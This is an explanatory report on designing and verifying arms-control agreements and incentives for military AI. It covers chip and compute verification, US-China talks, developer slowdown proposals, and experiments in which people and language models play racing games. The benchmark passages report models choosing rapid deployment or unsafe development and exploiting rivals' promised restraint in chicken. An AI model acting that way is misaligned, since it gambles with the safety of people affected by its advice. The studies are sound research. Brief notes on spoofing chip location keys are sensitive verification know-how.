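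They expect military AI to fall in the dead zone and the obstacles to be insurmountable. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that AI also has no equivalent of the physical test used under the 1987 treaty. Inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Researchers can partly read a model's internal workings, but not well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

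Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful. They think governments could probably verify many AI agreements, even if they needed to do so very soon, given enough political will and access. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the most advanced development, so they have a reason to look for solutions. But their assessment mostly concerns chips and the largest training runs, which need buildings, electricity and parts from a few suppliers, while Vaynman and Volpe's mostly concerns military applications, whose code can run on many kinds of hardware. The designer of an agreement can therefore avoid some of the dead zone by limiting something physical or visible.

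### What states can limit and check

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research.

| Limit on | Method | Readiness | Assessed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of chips | Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Possible now, with access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Location of chips | Chips prove where they are | Probably needs better chip security | Scher and Thiergart |
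| Large training runs | Cloud companies' usage records | Now, but these miss privately owned computers | Ansari |
| Large training runs | Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Ansari |
| Large training runs | Power consumption | Now for a rough picture; near-term for identifying AI | Ansari |
| Large training runs | Software that recognises AI training | Now if operators cooperate; near-term if they try to evade it | Ansari |
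| Large training runs | Slow data links between groups of chips | Minor changes to existing technology | Scher and Thiergart |
| Large training runs | Re-running samples of declared work | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Scher and Thiergart |
| Large training runs | Meters built into chips | Needs research | Ansari |
| A model's abilities | Tests in a sealed computing environment | Basic versions soon; may not be secure against states | Scher and Thiergart |

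A chip can show roughly where it is by answering signals from servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can fake the location. Physical inspections avoid this weakness, but they require an accurate count of chips, which is hard to get after years of smuggling. A single training run could also be split across hidden sites, such as ten sites with 5,000 chips each.

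Monitoring power use is a good way to find large data centres, but it reveals little about what they are doing. Training BLOOM, a language model from 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, or 0.15% of the load of a 100-megawatt data centre.

Software that recognises AI training from power, network and chip data has been 95% accurate in tests. Suppose it misses 5% of forbidden training runs and wrongly flags 5% of permitted jobs. If it examines 1,000 jobs, of which 10 are forbidden runs, it will flag 9 or 10 of those runs and about 50 permitted jobs, so only about one flag in six will be correct. Such flags are useful for deciding where to send inspectors, but they would hardly justify a government ending a treaty.

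Re-running samples is more convincing. The operator declares what every chip did, and inspectors repeat randomly chosen pieces of the work to see whether the results match. If forbidden training takes up 5% of the chip time, checking five samples gives a 23% chance of catching it, which is just enough in the opening example, and checking 20 gives a 64% chance. The work has to be re-run in a data centre that both governments trust with their secrets, which is hard to find.

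Slow data links require less trust. Each group of, say, 128 chips would have fast internal connections but only a slow link to the outside, which is enough for sending text but not for training a large model across groups. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, has about 2 terabytes of updates to exchange. At 10 megabytes a second, one exchange takes more than two days. Developers are learning to train with less communication, though, so the permitted speed would have to fall over time.

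Meters that count a chip's operations would give the most direct evidence. Nvidia's H100 already has suitable counters, but they were designed for debugging, and software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop secure hardware and another 4 years to deploy it widely. A programme that started now would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari fears that other countries may have ended the concentration of chipmaking by then, and also finds that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are generally the least ready.

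Even perfect meters would miss most battlefield AI, which can run on small models. Counting the platforms that carry these systems is often easier. Inspectors under the 1953 Korean armistice could count weapons only at named ports of entry, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe restricted when and where inspectors could look. This approach suits large uncrewed ships and aircraft, which can be counted without reading their software, but not small drones, because soldiers can quickly turn civilian drones into weapons.

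Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour where states cannot check capabilities. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their ships would not simulate attacks on each other, and each navy could see breaches for itself. A similar rule could require uncrewed ships to keep their distance from crewed ones. States could also invite observers to exercises and show them that an operator can stop an autonomous system. European states, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to invite observers to exercises in 1986. A demonstration would reveal little about the system's code, but observers would see only how the system behaved that day. The larger drawback of limiting behaviour, which Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge, is that a state may discover a violation only after the damage is done.

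No government will let a rival inspect the computers that control its nuclear weapons. But if the penalty for breaking the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which says humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, were 100 times the gain, a detection rate just above 1% would be enough to deter a violation. Defectors or intercepted messages might make detection that likely. A more serious problem is that the statement doesn't cover the information that reaches the person who decides. A president with ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning is formally in control, but may have no way to question the warning. The two governments could extend the statement to early warning and tell each other at which steps a person must confirm the data.

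### Making cheating expensive

Someone has to impose the penalty, which was 100 in the opening example. The simplest penalty, as in the repeated game, is for the other side to stop complying too. This needs no court, but the cheater loses only what the agreement was worth to it. If that is 8 in total, a side that gains 20 by cheating comes out ahead even if it is certain to be caught. If the agreement is worth 8 every year and each side values next year at 90% of this year, the cheater loses future benefits worth 72, and a 28% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating.

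Withdrawal can also end an agreement without repairing it. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of violating the 1987 missile treaty, argued with it for five years and then withdrew. A clause that allows a response in proportion to the breach might work better. For instance, if one side finds ten undeclared drone ships, the clause could let it build ten more of its own until the other side scraps the undeclared ones.

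The penalty for cheating can be larger if the cheat also loses something outside the agreement, such as access to chips. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, a party that alleged a serious breach could bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not veto the penalty. But the threat of a penalty deters cheating only if complying avoids it. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although inspectors were reporting that Iran complied, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. By the time Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions in 2025, the agreement had largely collapsed.

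In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a much harsher threat called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state aggressively sought to dominate others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. Fujimoto and Benz call this a prominent example of arms control for military AI, which stretches the term because the threat requires no agreement.

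The threat of sabotage is believable only if the attacker has more to fear from the project than from the attack. Suppose a state expects to lose 60 if its rival succeeds. It thinks sabotage has a 50% chance of stopping the project and a 10% chance of starting a war in which it would lose 500. Sabotage then prevents an expected loss of 30 but adds one of 50, so the state will not attack. If it expects to lose 200 from the rival's success, sabotage prevents an expected loss of 100 and is worthwhile. The threat might therefore deter a project that rivals see as a mortal danger, but not work on better drone software.

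Critics doubt it would work even for superintelligence. Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questioned in 2025 whether states could judge a rival's progress well enough and whether attacks would do lasting damage. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that the threshold for an attack must be clear and must come early enough to leave time to act.

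Threats of sabotage also make inspections harder to accept, because an attacker could use a list of a country's data centres to choose targets. Governments that want such lists should promise not to attack the sites on them. India and Pakistan made this promise for nuclear facilities in 1988, and have exchanged lists every January since 1992, including in years when they were fighting.

### Talks between the United States and China

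Recent talks between Washington and Beijing have not reached inspections or penalties. President Trump hosted President Xi at the White House on 24 September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. They also agreed on a direct channel for AI incidents, according to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House announced both agreements, and *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes that Beijing did not immediately comment. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) adds that the meeting left their competition over technology unresolved.

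An incident channel passes both tests easily, because neither side has to give up a weapon or admit an inspector. It could prevent a crisis if an autonomous boat rammed a foreign patrol ship by mistake. But the channel only works if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

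The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account is more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement on military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

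Bessent's version covers far more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and is much harder to check. A person could be "involved" by approving each target, by approving a list of 500 targets in the morning, or by switching the system on. Without a text, neither government can accuse the other of a breach, and the agreement cannot pass the first test. A useful first text could be short. It could name the decisions it covers, specify what the person must see and do, and commit both sides to demonstrating an abort command at one exercise a year.

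### The UN and the REAIM summits

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023 its members told a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report by the convention's review conference in November 2026. The members decide by consensus, so the states with the most advanced programmes can block a rule that would bind them. The convention also has no inspectors to check whether members comply.

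The UN General Assembly decides by majority. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for more talks on autonomous weapons, with Russia voting against. A year later, the United States joined Russia in opposing a similar resolution. A majority could still negotiate a treaty without them, as other countries did with landmines in 1997. Such a treaty might influence what allies are willing to buy, but it would not directly restrain the main rivals.

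The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produce voluntary principles. The United States and China both endorsed the first declaration, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the second, in Seoul in 2024. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the third, in A Coruña in February 2026, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said there that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to fall behind their adversaries. Voluntary principles don't change those incentives, but they can help countries that already intend to be careful agree on terms and methods of review.

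### Developers' calls for a verified slowdown

Some of the pressure for verification now comes from AI companies. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, has 1,171 signatories from leading developers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They warn that automated AI research could outpace people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, though they do not call for an immediate one.

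The heads of the companies went further on 12 September, when the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like that of employees, to check its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on speed, with government help where the law stands in the way.
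3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators. The proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) include laws on risk assessment, audits and limits on AI that improves itself.

Embedded evaluators resemble the third party that Coe and Vaynman suggest for states, which would see everything and report only whether both sides kept the rules. This works only if both sides trust the third party. American companies might accept an American evaluator such as METR, but the Chinese government would probably want a different one.

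Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Anthropic is ahead in the race it wants to slow. A slower pace could protect its lead. China has a similar suspicion about the United States, and called the plan a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Beijing has some reason for that view, because Amodei wants to keep the chip controls while seeking China's cooperation, and a joint slowdown would then preserve an American advantage.

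These proposals also concern how fast companies develop models, not how armed forces use them. An evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI could confirm that a training run had stopped, but would not normally see how a military uses a finished model on a classified network. Governments would have to give evaluators access to that information.

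## Testing a design and telling whether it is working

The payoffs in the earlier examples show how a party should respond to an incentive, but people may respond differently. Before adopting a design, a ministry can study how people behave in similar games, simulate the incentive, let officials play through it and try it on a few real purchases. Once the design is in force, the ministry has to work out whether the incentive caused any observed change in behaviour.

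### People in laboratory games

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, covering 2,415 people and 157,170 choices. In the repeated games, each round had a known probability of being followed by another, which plays the same role as the discount factor. People cooperated more when lasting cooperation was possible in theory, but many did not cooperate even then. By the seventh game, 49% cooperated in the first round when it was possible, and 14% when it was not.

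Their statistical estimates also give rough cooperation rates for the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier.

| Payoffs and experience | Discount factor 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, first game | 51% | 56% | 58% |
| Original, 15th game | 43% | 64% | 75% |
| Racing alone worth 4 instead of 5, 15th game | 50% | 71% | 81% |
| Mutual restraint worth 4 instead of 3, 15th game | 55% | 75% | 84% |

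The 15th-game figures in the first column are probably too high, because observed rates at a factor of 0.5 ranged from 15% to 49% in the seventh game. The direction of the effects is more reliable. Patience and better payoffs both help, but patience makes little difference until people have played several games. Governments rarely get that much practice, so a new agreement may resemble the first row more than the others.

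The payoff for holding back while the other side races also matters, although it does not appear in the theoretical condition for lasting restraint. At a discount factor of 0.875, 86% cooperated when being exploited did little harm, but only about a third did when the payoffs were equivalent to 4, 3, 1 and, for holding back alone, −6. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that a stricter condition predicts cooperation better. Under this condition, restraint must still be the better choice if the other side is equally likely to race from the start or to hold back until someone cheats. For the original payoffs, this raises the required discount factor from 0.5 to 0.6. Cooperation becomes common only well above the threshold, so a designer should leave a margin. The designer can also lower the threshold by compensating a party that is left holding back alone.

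Stag hunts also require trust. In the main experiment of *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020), 70 students played 16 stag hunts at once in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. Five of the games show the pattern. "Trust needed" is how likely the partner must be to cooperate to make cooperating worthwhile.

| Trust needed | Cooperated in round 1 | Cooperated in round 15 |
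|---|---|---|
| 24% | 84% | 97% |
| 40% | 74% | 80% |
| 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 67% | 44% | 10% |
| 91% | 40% | 9% |

The earlier stag hunt with a disaster loss of 2.5 also needs two-thirds trust, and in the experiment cooperation at that level nearly disappeared. This is a reason to keep improving the payoffs after a prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt. But the exact rates depend on the setting and the group. When other students played only one game at a time, more of them cooperated, even in a game that needed 62% trust. In one game that needed only 43% trust, cooperation rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another.

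*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* comes closer to the subject. The study analysed the choices of 338 people who played companies in a two-player race. Safe development moved a player forward 1 step per round and unsafe development 1.5 steps, and the leader at the end won a prize. A winner who had chosen unsafe development could lose everything, with a maximum probability of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but there was no significant difference. People were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind and after their rival had chosen it.

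These last two findings are exploratory and do not establish causes, but they suggest that a larger penalty may achieve less than reassuring the side that is behind or stopping the first unsafe move. In all of these experiments, individuals played for small sums and saw exactly what the other player had done, whereas a government has many decision-makers and often has poor information about its rival.

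### Simulated rewards and punishments

Simulations can test combinations of incentives that would be too expensive to try on people. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues simulated 100 developers that meet in pairs and tend to copy the more successful strategies. In each round, safe developers pay 1 and advance one step, while unsafe developers pay nothing and advance s steps (usually 1.5). Each pair shares a benefit of 4 per round in proportion to their speed, and the first to complete 100 steps wins 10,000. If an unsafe winner suffers a disaster, it loses everything.

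The results depend on the probability of disaster:

- Below 1 − 1/s, or 33% at a speed of 1.5, unsafe development is better for the developers as a group, because the faster progress outweighs the risk.
- Between 33% and 78%, the group would do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe development spreads because an unsafe developer always beats a safe one to the prize.
- Above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%, safe development spreads without any incentive.

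Han and colleagues then let safe developers give up some of their own speed to slow down unsafe rivals or speed up safe ones. In practice, a developer might punish one rival by refusing to share technology with it, and reward another by sharing knowledge or staff.

Punishment helps most in the middle range. At a 75% risk, when either incentive set its user back one step and changed the other developer's speed by one step, unsafe development made up 34% of the population in the long run with punishment and 90% with rewards. Punishment worked even though the punishers stopped their own progress completely to cut their rivals' speed from 1.5 to 0.5. Rewards did better when the incentives set their users back further but had a much larger effect. With a setback of 1.5 and an effect of 3, the unsafe share was 16% with rewards and 26% with punishment.

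At a 25% risk, punishment that harmed its target a lot and the punisher little suppressed fast development that would have left the developers better off. Rewards did not have this side effect, so Han and colleagues recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and punishment when it is clearly high.

This advice needs adjusting for military AI because the model counts only the developers' own losses. If a disaster also harms outsiders by as much as the prize is worth, the risk below which speed is better overall falls from a third to a sixth, so punishment at a 25% risk would no longer be excessive. The winner-takes-all prize is also a strong assumption. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that most such models make it, although several AI systems may coexist. A ministry that splits its orders among suppliers should run the simulation again with a divided prize.

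### Role-play with human players

In a role-play, players can try things the designer did not think of. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which teams play governments and AI companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the game's developers saw companies usually end up racing, and often stress safety to governments while giving it a low priority internally. They also saw that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. A designer who sees this in a game should rely less on companies' safety statements and check what an agreement offers the side that is behind.

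RAND, a US research organisation, runs exercises called Day After AGI, each of which combines an acute crisis with a step towards transformative AI (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). In four documented runs, players formed a simulated committee of the US National Security Council and had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). RAND's Rich Girven counts 52 runs of nine scenarios and over 1,400 player hours, and says the aim is to prepare rather than predict. The Hoover Institution's game is closer to a military decision. Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, in *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, asked people from government, the armed forces, industry and academia how to use a new AI tool in a crisis over Taiwan.

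A ministry can use such a game to look for loopholes in its own draft of a contract clause or treaty. It could give one team the text and reward it for finding a way around the rules. Measuring the effect of a clause is harder. Suppose an agreement collapses in three of four games without the clause and in one of four with it. If the clause had no effect and four of the eight games ended in collapse, chance alone would produce at least that large a difference in the clause's favour about 24% of the time. Players also know that nobody will die, so a game is better for finding weaknesses than for estimating how often they will matter.

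### Language models as players

Language models can play thousands of games cheaply. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios in *GT-HARMBENCH*. They started from a public repository of AI risks and had GPT-5.1 match the risks to six standard games from game theory, write the scenarios and filter out poor ones. In one prisoner's dilemma, the model being tested advises a defence minister who must choose between verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and rapid deployment. Grok 4.1 Fast chose rapid deployment, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits.

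In the main test, each model played against itself. The scores show how often it reached the outcome with the highest total payoff.

| Game | Scenarios | Average of 15 models | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% | 98% | 2% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | 92% | 54% |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% | 70% | 20% |
| All six games | 1,535 | 61% | 87% | 35% |

Cobben and colleagues also tested five interventions on six models. A trusted mediator that gave each side private advice raised the average score by 31 percentage points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3. In the game of chicken, contracts increased the rate of mutual crashes from 6% to 38%, because models that predicted the other side would swerve often drove straight. Designers should check real agreements for the same problem, since a promise of restraint can encourage a rival to race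 when the incentives resemble those in chicken.

The scores are weak evidence of what governments would do. A researcher using Claude Opus 4.5 to represent a defence ministry would conclude that the prisoner's dilemma is almost harmless, while one using Grok 4.1 Fast would conclude the opposite. Wording also affects the results. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and showed only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemmas, models chose the selfish option about 91% of the time on average.

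Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave AI models the same race game that the 338 people had played. People chose unsafe development 56% of the time in the first five rounds, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but with a different mix of strategies. Individual people varied across almost the whole range, while each model mostly stayed within a narrow band. A simulated group of rivals may therefore leave out the unusually reckless or cautious government that decides the outcome.

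A model may also not understand the game. Pham and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, correctly recalled the rules 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time. Stronger models probably do better, but even a model that calculates perfectly doesn't face voters, rival ministries or the loss of soldiers, as a government does.

Models are still useful for finding loopholes before people play the game. If an armed force plans to use a model for advice, that model's choices also matter directly, so the force should test that exact model with the instructions and information it will have in service.

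### Running a pilot

A pilot shows how real bidders respond. A ministry that wants to give safeguards more weight when it scores bids could apply the new weight to a random half of similar purchases for a year and compare the two groups. It should write down in advance what it expects and what result would make it drop the new weight. Otherwise it will be tempted to judge the change by whichever measure improved.

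The number of bids limits what a pilot can detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of bidders that complete full tests, the ministry needs about 100 independent bids in each group. Detecting a rise from 30% to 80% takes only about 15 in each group. A ministry that buys a few large systems a year cannot run such a test, but it could pool results with allies or start with small software purchases.

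When random selection is not possible, a funder can compare applicants just above and just below the cutoff for a grant, as in the study of US Air Force awards. Export controls and treaties usually offer only one case, so the evidence for them will be weaker.

### Signs to watch once a design is in force

The ministry should record each measure for at least a year or two before the design takes effect, and keep recording it for similar activities that the design does not cover.

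| Instrument | Sign of success | Sign of failure | If it has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement rules | Fewer failures per 1,000 hours of use in the field | Test scores rise, but field failures do not fall | Failures follow the same trend in purchases outside the rule |
| Contract terms | Auditors find fewer breaches per 1,000 sampled uses | Emergency exceptions grow faster than use | The breach rate matches that of contracts without the clause |
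| Funding conditions | Partners start new joint work without a grant | Partners separate after the last payment | Rejected consortia carry out the same projects anyway |
| Export controls with conditional access | Buyers adopt the safeguards and keep them between shipments | Chips go missing, or buyers drop the safeguards after delivery | Countries without the offer adopt the safeguards just as often |
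| Agreement between rivals | Each side fields fewer limited systems than it had planned | Inspectors find undeclared systems or cannot get in | Each side fields exactly what it had planned |

If auditors find few breaches, the parties may be complying or the auditors may be missing violations. To find out which, the ministry can plant harmless test breaches. If it plants 20 and the auditors find 5, they are catching about a quarter. If they also find 3 real breaches, that suggests about 12 took place, assuming real breaches are as easy to find as planted ones.

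### A before-and-after comparison that misleads

Suppose a supplier sells chips to a rival on condition that the rival limits its tests of autonomous drones. The rival ran 40 tests in the year before the deal and 24 in the year after, so the supplier's government announces that the deal prevented 16 tests.

In the same year, however, a battery shortage disrupted all of the rival's drone programmes. Tests of remotely piloted drones, which the deal does not cover, fell by 40%, from 50 to 30. The same percentage fall would have reduced autonomous tests from 40 to 24 without any deal, so the best estimate of the deal's effect is zero.

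The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Suppose a border crisis makes the rival test more of everything instead.

| Event | Autonomous tests | Piloted tests | Autonomous tests expected without the deal | Apparent effect | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery shortage | 40 to 24 | 50 to 30 | 24 | 16 fewer | None |
| Border crisis | 40 to 44 | 50 to 70 | 56 | 4 more | 12 fewer |

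In the second case, the deal seems to have failed although it probably held back a large increase.

This method works only if the numbers of autonomous and piloted drone tests would have changed by the same percentage without the deal. The government should check whether they did in earlier years. It should also check whether the deal has led the rival to move engineers from autonomous to piloted drones. Such a move would raise the number of piloted tests, and the comparison would exaggerate the deal's effect.

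After the battery shortage, the supplier should keep the next contract short and watch the number of tests as supplies recover. If piloted tests return to 50 while autonomous tests stay near 24, the limit is probably working. If autonomous tests return to 40, the rival is getting the chips without giving up anything.
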